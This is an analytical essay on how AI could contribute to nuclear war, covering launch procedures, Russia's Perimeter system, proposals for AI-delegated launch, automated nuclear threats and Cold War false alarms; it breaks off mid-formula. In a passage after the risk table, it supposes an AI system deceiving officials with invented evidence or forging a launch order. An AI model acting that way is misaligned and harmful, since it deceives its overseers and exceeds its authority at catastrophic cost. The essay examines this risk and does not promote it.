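# Whether AI could trigger nuclear war, and how large the risk is over the coming century

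## How a nuclear launch is decided, and where AI could enter

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a nuclear war through the computers that warn of an attack, the software that advises a leader, the links that carry a launch order, or the fears that new military technology creates between rival states. Armed forces have used computers for some of this work since the 1950s, but governments began to treat AI as a nuclear question only recently. In *Nukes and AI*, a conversation recorded by ChinaTalk, former US arms-control official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. He says Pentagon colleagues found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would use AI that way.

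Nine states hold nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that they had about 12,200 warheads in January 2025. Russia had roughly 5,500, the United States 5,200 and China 600. The Russian and American figures include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. About 2,100 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, were on ballistic missiles at high alert and could be launched within minutes of an order. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear forces, had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026.

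The claim that AI might trigger a nuclear war can mean three things. AI could give the launch order itself. Its output could lead a person to give the order, as when warning software reports missiles that do not exist and a president believes the report. Or its effects could create the crisis in which a person gives the order. For example, a government that thinks AI has made its hidden submarines findable may decide that waiting is too dangerous, even if every computer is working properly. The distinction matters because a ban on machines giving the order would do nothing about false warnings or frightened governments.

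### Always and never

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a patchwork that grew over decades without an overall design.

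Every nuclear command system has to meet two demands, which American officials call "always/never". When the President orders a launch, the forces must always be able to carry it out, even after an attack has wrecked much of the network. And no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the President's authority.

As Cortino and Murphy note, the two demands conflict. In 1961 the United States developed a missile to broadcast launch codes if leaders could no longer transmit them, which is close to the limit of what can be done for "always". Permissive action links, the electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons, serve "never". Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that designers meant these locks to slow a launch and leave time for a last human check. The main attraction of AI in a command system is speed, so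 a tool that helps with "always" also needs close scrutiny for its effect on "never".

### Four steps in about thirty minutes

The sequence begins with early warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor within minutes of liftoff, and radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile. A missile launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine nearer the American coast perhaps half that, according to a Congressional Research Service note on launch authority.

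Officers then assess whether the warning indicates an attack. US procedure calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar, because something that causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to produce a matching radar track. Satellites detect the launch, but radars detect the missile only later in its flight, so getting the second reading takes time. Meanwhile, officers convene a series of conference calls. Hays writes that the early calls examine the warning data, a missile attack conference follows if the evidence grows stronger, and a final call oversees the sending of orders. He adds that a satellite indication alone might be enough to wake the President.

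According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the US President has had sole authority over nuclear use since 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper known as NSC-30, and the Pentagon reaffirmed the rule in 2024. The Secretary of Defense and senior commanders join a call with the President to describe the attack and explain the options. They can advise, but neither they nor Congress can veto the decision. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than a refusal. The President picks from a book of prepared war plans in the "football", a case that a military aide carries close by, or asks for a new plan if time allows.

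Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than 10 minutes of a 30-minute process to absorb the information, review the options and choose. This decision window runs from when a warning reaches a leader to the last moment at which forces could still carry out an order. If the estimate is right, the other steps take more than 20 minutes. A submarine's missile with a 15-minute flight would land before the process finished, so the other steps would have to run much faster or the President would lose the chance to respond before impact.

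The last steps are sending the order and carrying it out. The President proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". Staff at the Pentagon and at Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska that runs US nuclear forces, turn the order into a short encrypted message and send it simultaneously by satellite, radio and aircraft. Submerged submarines receive it at very low radio frequencies, which penetrate seawater. The crews then compare the message with sealed codes already on board, and no one person can complete the procedure alone, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*. Commanders can recall a bomber, but they cannot recall or disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

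### Launch on warning, or waiting

The time pressure comes from launch on warning, the option of firing in retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. This option is most attractive when missiles are in fixed silos, which an attacker can target in advance, or when leaders fear decapitation, an attack that kills the people or cuts the links needed to order retaliation.

A state can instead wait if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons and communications would survive a nuclear attack for it to retaliate. States usually rely on missile submarines for this because they are hard for an enemy to find. Hays distinguishes between firing on confirmed warning, firing after the first detonations, and waiting out the whole attack before choosing a response. American plans contain elements of all three, and the United States deliberately leaves rivals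 unsure which it would use.

Analysts disagree about whether to keep the prompt option. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics point to several false warnings during the Cold War and argue that a President who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that the President is always free to wait, that nobody today is likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. The defence is reasonable, but it depends on how a leader behaves in those ten minutes.

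A false warning is most dangerous when a leader is prepared to fire before impact. A leader who waits will learn that the warning was false when no explosions come. Submarines give leaders a reason to wait, because they are hard to find and therefore likely to survive an attack and be able to retaliate. Technology that made them easier to find would weaken that reason and make errors in the warning system more dangerous.

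### Who decides elsewhere

Launch authority varies among other nuclear states. France's president decides alone, much as the American president does. Britain's prime minister writes "letters of last resort" telling missile submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with home; Hays finds no public evidence of an American equivalent. Russian doctrine gives the decision to the president and lists reliable data on incoming ballistic missiles among the conditions for nuclear use, so launch on warning is a declared option there. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership was killed. India's government announced in 2003 that only a political council under the prime minister may authorise nuclear use. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

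The time available also depends on distance. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan would have only minutes of warning in total if one fired missiles at the other, which is less than an American president might have for the decision alone.

### Four kinds of automation

"AI" covers very different technologies, and one of the oldest, rule-based automation, is already used in nuclear systems. It follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as raising an alarm if a radar return crosses certain thresholds. The American air-defence network of the 1950s processed radar data by computer, and the warning satellites of the 1970s automatically picked out missile plumes from background clutter. Engineers can read and test the rules, but the rules can fail in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

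Machine learning replaces written rules with patterns that a program extracts from examples. It can find patterns that no engineer would think to specify, so developers want to use it to distinguish real launches from debris and sunlight. But nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so the training examples of one have to come from tests and simulations. It is also harder to know in advance what a learned program will do with an input unlike anything in its training.

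Language models are machine-learning systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and reason in words. One could summarise intelligence for a commander or draft a list of options. An AI agent pursues a goal through a chain of actions, using other software, without a person approving each action. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has been developing autonomous agents to defend military networks against cyberattack. A nuclear system could launch by itself without any of the newer kinds of AI, using only a fixed rule and a relay.

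### In, on and out of the loop

People describe human control of a weapon as in, on, or out of the loop. A human is in the loop when a person must act before the weapon can fire. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself and the person supervising it can only stop an action already under way. A human is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time. If a ballistic missile can't be disabled after launch, a human on the loop provides very little protection unless they can interrupt the process before the missile leaves.

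These labels describe one action at a time, but a launch involves many. In the American sequence a person must make the decision, but software filters the sensor data before any officer sees it. The same difficulty can arise after the order is given. In the ChinaTalk conversation, former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A" in a future war, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the individual targets. A human would be in the loop for the order but not for the individual strikes. Vaddi stresses that no US nuclear delivery system works this way today. McGuire would draw the firm line at the first use of a nuclear weapon, and expects that once a nuclear war had begun, leaders would delegate many decisions, some of them perhaps to AI.

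### Where each danger belongs

The main pathways from AI to nuclear war enter the sequence at different points, and one of them starts before it.

| Point in the sequence | What AI could do there | How a launch could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | Make hidden forces easier to find, or speed up a conventional war | Leaders strike first because they fear losing their weapons |
| Detection and assessment | Combine sensor data and sort real launches from clutter | A false or misleading warning convinces a leader that an attack has begun |
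| Decision | Summarise the situation, predict the enemy's reaction, propose options | A leader follows bad advice, or a machine holds the authority to order launch |
| Transmission and execution | Route messages, check codes, guide weapons | An AI system acting without authorisation forges an order or interferes with a weapon |

Unauthorised action by an AI does not fit into a single row of the table. An AI system trying to cause a launch might find it much harder to defeat the locks and codes at the end of the sequence than to deceive the people in the middle with invented evidence. In that case, people would order the launch themselves because they believed the AI's false evidence.

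Analysts also rank the uses by danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* treats better communications and decision support as relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, and automated retaliatory launch as something to avoid. Few would dispute the warning against automated launch. The argument for the other uses is that faster, clearer information gives leaders more time to decide, and Hays accepts that well-designed AI could do this. The extra time helps only if leaders use it to think, and Hays also warns that predictive software might suggest striking first more quickly than they could weigh the politics of doing so.

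### AI in nuclear systems in 2026

The public record shows much automation in these systems but little modern AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the technologies that current early-warning systems use to detect and track possible launches as semi-automated. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that separates missile trajectories from clutter. Strategic Command has begun exploring AI to speed up human decisions, and its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in 2025 that people would keep authority over those decisions. But according to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of its nuclear command. The Air Force's AI-driven battle-management network has no formal nuclear role.

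The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, reached a similar view when War on the Rocks asked them in June 2026 to revisit the subject. They judged that nuclear AI "is clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They thought progress was continuing, though, and gave the cyber defence of nuclear command systems as an example.

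Outsiders can check only some of this. The Pentagon's directives on certifying equipment for nuclear command are classified. Hays reports that the military is deploying networks of smaller satellites faster than anyone is settling how to certify them, and that some may feed data into nuclear warning without that certification. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034, so the equipment of 2026 is a poor guide to that of 2040. Outsiders can check even less about other countries, and Vaddi calls the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret".

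AI could also affect nuclear crises even if it has only a minor role in nuclear command. Scharre and Depp list intelligence analysis among the priority uses, and intelligence shapes what leaders believe long before a satellite detects anything. In one incident, apparently from the spring of 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons, and US forces came close to boarding it, according to the Pentagon as cited in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist quoted there, said that public reports pointed to an analyst who had used a chatbot to help write the report. The account is second-hand, and nobody was close to giving a nuclear order. But if the boarding had gone ahead, American forces would have confronted a Chinese vessel because of a mistake, even though the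 software involved had no connection to any nuclear command system.

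## Handing the launch order to a machine

A machine could start a nuclear war most directly by giving the launch order. In a delegated launch, a machine gives that order, or releases the authority to give it, under conditions that people set beforehand. The Soviet Union developed the best-known such system in the 1970s and 1980s, long before modern AI, and Russia still operates it. A state might want one today to guarantee retaliation after an attack that destroys its leadership, or to make its nuclear threats more believable.

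### Perimeter, step by step

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, describes Dead Hand as a whole approach to nuclear command and Perimeter as one of several communication systems that serve it (*Is the Dead Hand back?*, 2026). Western writers often treat the two as one machine. From the early 1970s, Soviet planners expected mainly to ride out an attack and retaliate afterwards, so they needed a way to send the launch order even if the attack had destroyed Moscow.

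In Podvig's account, when early warning detects an attack, the leadership issues a "preliminary command", which only enables command centres to transmit a launch order later. The centres then wait for that order from the central command post. They can issue it on their own only if they have lost contact with the leadership and have confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Once the order is issued, Perimeter fires command missiles, which fly across the country broadcasting it to missile silos and, in later versions, to mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. Surviving silo missiles launch without any action by their crews.

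A more familiar version comes from the journalist Nicholas Thompson. He drew on interviews with former Soviet arms officials and on US Defense Department documents, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009). The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise his account in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone has turned the system on, it monitors radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detects one, it checks for a working link to the leadership. If there is none, launch authority passes to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, added that if the link still worked and no further sign of attack came for 15 minutes to an hour, the system would shut down, on the assumption that someone with authority was alive to decide.

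The two versions differ on when the system becomes active. Podvig thinks the preliminary command would normally follow the detection of missiles, whereas Yarynich described an official switching the system on in a crisis. A system that is active for a few minutes has far fewer chances to fail than one that is active for a month. But both versions require actual nuclear explosions, so a false radar track might lead to the preliminary command but could not satisfy the remaining conditions. Those conditions might be met if a nuclear weapon exploded by accident during a communications failure.

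### The dispute over the people in the bunker

In the early 1990s, former Soviet officials gave incompatible accounts of whether the Soviet Union had a system that could launch its missiles automatically. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would fire every missile automatically even if all the leaders were dead. Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser on doctrine, said the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a defence official in the Communist Party's Central Committee, said the system was in operation by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. The journalist David Hoffman later described three duty officers in a deep bunker who would have to decide whether to launch the command missiles.

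Podvig has the best evidence on this point, a Soviet document containing a complaint that a proposal for automatic operation was not getting enough attention. The forces were therefore not running the system automatically at the time, and even the proposal would have switched it to automatic mode only during a crisis. But the design allowed automatic operation. Once the leadership had issued the preliminary command, a confirmed attack could complete the sequence with no further human action.

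The question came up again in September 2026. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes a joint investigation that found Russia had greatly expanded a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Podvig agrees that the upgrade was major but objects to the word "reactivated" because Russia never switched the system off. Victor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade, has written that the system can now run in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Podvig replies that it could already do so in the 1980s.

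Podvig also doubts that the distinction matters at this late stage. If an officer has orders to turn a key when a red light comes on, he argues, connecting the light directly to the key changes very little. He has a point, but an episode he takes from Yarynich's book suggests that people can still make a difference. The Rocket Forces' command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error. An officer in a sealed bunker who had lost contact with Moscow would have much less information, though he could still refuse to turn the key.

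### Retaliation after decapitation

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued for an American version on the grounds that the President was running out of time to decide. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles had cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin expected hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at least five times the speed of sound, to leave perhaps six minutes between launch and impact. Hard-to-detect cruise missiles could also destroy parts of the command system before anyone knew an attack had begun. If an enemy believed it could prevent retaliation this way, deterrence would fail.

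They considered three remedies: making American forces better able to survive a first strike, attacking first if intelligence indicated that an enemy was preparing to strike, and placing missiles close enough to rivals that the rivals would face the same time pressure. Their fourth option was a command system based on AI. The President would approve responses to different kinds of attack in advance. The system would detect an attack, select a response from those approved and direct the forces to carry it out.

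This system would go much further than Perimeter, as Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge, because it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Perimeter can wait for nuclear explosions because its purpose is to retaliate after them. A system meant to respond to an attack within six minutes has to act on sensor readings before anything explodes, so a false reading could be enough to start a war.

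Lowther and McGiffin called AI "no panacea" and noted that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repeated play, as it can learn the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking decision time rather than any particular remedy. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the United States should not build a dead hand at all.

The strongest objection is that their first remedy deals with the same problem at less risk. A state with a second-strike capability does not have to retaliate quickly. A president can also delegate launch authority to people. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorized subordinates to launch in various circumstances. In the ChinaTalk conversation, McGuire argues that Russia automated because its leaders did not trust their officers to carry out the order, whereas the United States has trained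 crews and has planned extensively for decapitation, though this is an American official's view of a rival. Podvig gives a more common motive, which is that any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

A better argument for a dead hand than speed is that it would reduce the pressure to launch on warning. Yarynich said that Perimeter also protected against hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. This benefit depends on the leader trusting the system, and on the system waiting for explosions, as Perimeter does and the 2019 proposal would not. Submarines with sealed orders can provide the same reassurance without automating the launch decision.

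### Automation as a threat

A state could also use delegated launch to get its way in a dispute. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying one out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can instead threaten a risk of nuclear war rather than a deliberate attack. In his example, two climbers are roped together. One can hardly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge until the danger of slipping persuades the other to give in.

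The target's choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear launch if the target resists, *H* the harm a launch would do to it, and *V* the value of resisting. A target that weighs only these things yields when

*p × H > V*

Suppose that resisting is worth 10 units to the target and a nuclear strike would do it 100 units of harm. The target should yield if it puts the chance of a launch above 10%. If a human leader makes the threat, the target might put the chance at 5%. The expected harm is then 5 units, so it resists. If automation raised that estimate to 40%, the expected harm would be 40 units and the target would yield.

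In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation could have this effect because a computer will carry out an irrational threat unless its designers program it not to. Other ways for leaders to commit themselves in advance, such as public promises or giving launch authority to junior officers, still leave a person to decide whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the temptation to automate would be greatest for a state that feared decapitation or a rapid conventional defeat, or was already losing on the battlefield.

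But the inequality covers only the target's side. If the target resists anyway, the machine launches, and the state that built it faces the retaliation it hoped to avoid. A leader who was bluffing could back down when the target resisted, but an automated system that let him do so would be a weaker threat.

### The cost of a false launch

Both arguments have to be weighed against the annual rate of false launches. This is the chance that a system with no previous false launch will fire in a given year without the attack or provocation it was built to respond to. Nobody knows this rate for any real or proposed system, so the numbers here are only illustrations.

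If a system that is always on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false launch each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. At 1 in 100 a year it would be 63%, and at 1 in 10,000 about 1%.

Now suppose that a state without a dead hand faces a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a decapitating attack, and that having one halves that chance. The system then prevents a 1 in 4,000 risk each year and adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of a false launch. If the two kinds of war would be equally bad, it creates four times as much danger as it removes. The system would be worth having only if its false-launch rate were below 1 in 4,000 a year. Showing that from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 12,000 years of operation without a false launch. Engineers can simulate those years much faster, but a simulation contains only the failures someone thought to include.

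Switching the system on only in crises would greatly reduce the risk. Ten crises of a month each would mean ten months of exposure in a century, and at the original rate of 1 in 1,000 a year the total risk would fall below 0.1%. That figure is probably too low, because in a crisis forces are moving and sensors may be under attack. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn of hacking, and they cite the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which they blame on automated flight software. If two rivals had such systems, a false launch by one could also cause real explosions that trigger the other's system.

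### What British politicians and citizens said

No state has openly made an automated nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz had no historical record to examine and used survey experiments instead. They questioned 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024.

Everyone read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. In the first version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft to defend it. In the second, he explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. Some respondents read that Putin would control the launch, and others read that AI would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention. There were too few MPs to divide into groups, so they read both of these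 variants in random order.

Automation made the threat more believable to the public. The 2026 article reports a rise of over 13 percentage points in belief that Russia would launch. The 2025 manuscript reports a 12.3-point rise in the first public sample's average estimate of that probability. In that sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when he kept control. The second survey left out a sentence telling people that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to resist was no longer statistically significant.

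The MPs reacted differently. They put the chance of a Russian launch at 39.1% under the automated threat and 38.5% under the human one, a difference too small to mean anything. But their support for backing down was about 9 points higher when the threat was automated.

The simple inequality doesn't easily explain this result, because the MPs became more willing to yield while *p* hardly changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. They also suggest that an unprecedented machine threat might make retreat easier to justify to voters. That would lower *V* in the inequality, because standing firm would bring a smaller political reward.

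The experiment shows that automation can shift opinions, but the effects are modest. It cannot show what a government would do, because respondents had no allies to deal with and no troops in Estonia. The hardest problem for a state making such a threat would be convincing others that the system was on, but the scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed it.

### Bluffing and proof

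A real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine existed and was active. It could not easily publish the code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. Even an inspector who saw the program would not know whether someone had changed it afterwards or kept a hidden off switch. If the threat works, a government also has a strong reason to bluff, because a successful bluff brings the same concessions with no risk of a false launch.

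Targets know this too and should discount such claims, but Schwartz and Horowitz give several reasons why they might not do so completely. Recent progress in AI makes the technology plausible. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to use it, and an autocrat who distrusts his officers may seem to prefer a machine. Intercepted messages or human spies could support the claim. The target also does not need to be certain that the system is real. In the example above, the machine would launch with a 40% chance. A target that put the chance of the system being real at 25%, and the chance of a launch without it at zero, would already be at the 10% threshold.

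After a few bluffs about automated launch have been exposed, a target might dismiss a real threat and cross the line that triggers it. Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to rehearse its response to automated threats. They also favour a binding ban, although they concede that verifying compliance might be impossible.

### The case that no leader will delegate

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, takes the opposing view that no government is likely to hand nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. Its central argument is that people who reach the top of a government trust their own judgement too much to surrender the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. In China, authority over nuclear weapons rests with one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission. An elected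 leader who proposed giving the decision to AI would face a public outcry and probably lose office.

The commentary also gives reasons to doubt that the technology could be trusted. There are no data from a nuclear war to train a system on, and an enemy could try to manipulate its inputs. Armed forces also have little use for such a system, because nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance. AI is valuable in conventional war, where targets move and commanders have to find them repeatedly. The most concrete evidence is a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

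These arguments are persuasive for the next few years. Schwartz and Horowitz, who take automated threats more seriously than most, also think that most leaders are unlikely to automate launch. China's published requests are useful evidence of what an army is trying to buy, although a government might leave out its most sensitive nuclear projects. But the claim that leaders will never automate launch is much stronger, and several of the arguments weaken over a century.

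The argument about power applies to leaders who are alive and in contact with their forces. A dead hand system takes over when the leader is dead or cut off, so a ruler who trusts nobody else with the decision might see it as a way to keep control. Soviet leaders built a system that could do this, which is evidence against the claim that no government would consider it, although the claim gets some support from the fact that they appear to have kept people in the launch sequence.

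*North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the country revised its constitution in March 2026 and published it in November, strengthening Kim Jong Un's authority over its nuclear forces. *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* (Bulin) reports that Article 89 lets Kim delegate nuclear use to a command whose members he appoints. A separate law requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack threatens the command system. Andrei Lankov, a Korea specialist quoted in IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*, thinks the killing of much of Iran's leadership earlier in 2026 terrified Pyongyang. These provisions give authority to officials, and "automatically" seems to describe their orders rather than a machine. Still, a highly personal dictatorship has arranged for others to launch its weapons, and its apparent motive, fear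 that an attack would kill its leaders, is the same one that led Moscow to build Perimeter.

The lack of training data hinders machine learning, but a launch decision can be delegated without machine learning. Perimeter relies on a short set of rules about explosions and broken communication links, which required no training on past wars. Public distrust of AI could also fade. ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider says driverless cars already drive better than people, and he expects AI to overtake humans at many intelligence tasks within five or ten years. Vaddi replies that using nuclear weapons is a political decision, and that governments could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago if they had wanted to. His answer is the best support for the AI Frontiers position because it suggests that the main barrier has been reluctance rather than poor technology.

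Reluctance to delegate launch would have to hold in many states for a long time, however. Nine nuclear states over ten decades make 90 "state-decades". If the decisions were independent, the chance of adoption in each state-decade would have to be below about 1 in 850 to give 90% confidence that no state would delegate launch. The decisions would not be independent, since one state's choice could encourage or frighten others, and the number of nuclear states may change. Even so, such a low figure is hard to justify for a frightened government with a small arsenal and a few minutes of warning. A system that a state switches on in a crisis, and that fires only after real explosions, is much more likely than a computer with standing authority to start a war.

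A government might also delegate the launch decision without deciding to. Podvig thinks the worrying automation is in the assessment of early-warning data and, in Russia, in the preliminary command that follows. The people who check the software's output at these points may come to approve it routinely, and a president who then gave the order would in effect be acting on a computer's judgement.

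## False or misleading warning of an attack

Warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks since at least 1960. A leader who believed such a report could start an inadvertent nuclear war, meaning one begun in the mistaken belief that the other side has attacked or is about to. In every known case, people found reasons to doubt the warning before it led to a launch. AI could make false warnings rarer, but could also make the remaining ones harder to doubt.

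### From sensor to warning

Two US senators investigated the American warning system in 1980 after a series of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), shows how much the system depended on human judgement. Hart and Goldwater explain that it compared the heat its satellites detected with recordings of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar in infrared. A less sensitive system might have missed a real launch, so the designers accepted frequent false detections and relied on people to identify them.

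Officers sorted warnings in conference calls, starting with a missile display conference between duty officers at four command posts. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for warning, thought there might be a threat, more senior people joined a threat assessment conference.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences. They held another 147 conferences, about two a week, over detections that might have been a threat to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the President. Officers therefore had constant practice in dismissing false detections.

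Computers and communications equipment could also produce a false message when the sensors had detected nothing. NORAD told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year.

### False alarms from 1960 to 1983

In October 1960 an American warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Radar measures distance by timing echoes. A pulse takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the moon and back, and if the equipment matches its echo to a more recent pulse, the moon will appear much closer than it is. Officers quickly realised that the report was false. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York, which made a surprise attack hard to believe.

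Early on 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In a White House memo from the same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) notes that the duty officer should technically have brought the defense secretary and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, into the call. The officer decided not to because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

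Five weeks later, on 9 November, a far larger attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to documents from the National Security Archive. A simulated attack, used for testing software, had entered the live warning system. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, but the President was not aboard.

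Radar stations reported to the warning centre that they were detecting no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that there was some scepticism from the beginning because tension between the superpowers was low. Hartinger, a general at NORAD, wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, which left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The popular explanation is that a technician loaded the wrong tape. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, reports that NORAD then installed a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would test software on the live system again.

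In March 1980 Soviet forces fired real missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a submarine exercise, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, the conference call ended after five minutes, once officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

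At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews started their engines anyway so that they could escape if the attack was real. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's display showed an attack too.

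The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in a communications device. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The fault recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. NORAD then changed the format of its test messages, and SAC told its duty officers that in most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the crews.

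The most famous false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Oko warning satellites. UPI (2019) describes repeated warnings that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. Petrov judged that the warnings were false. He later said that five missiles were too few for a real first strike and that he did not fully trust the new system. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds produced a signal like that of a rocket motor. Petrov's job was to assess warnings and report them, and the decision to launch belonged to others, although Gizmodo credits him with deciding not to launch a counterattack. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have doubted it.

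Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had caught the error and many more steps would have had to follow. This seems right for those two incidents. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks a similar error could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. If the launches of March 1980 had coincided with the chip failure in June, the satellites would have confirmed that missiles were in the air. NORAD fixed the test procedure and the messages, yet GAO told Congress in 1985 that "the false events have not stopped".

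### How much to believe an alarm

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects an attack if there is one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is

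*d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))*

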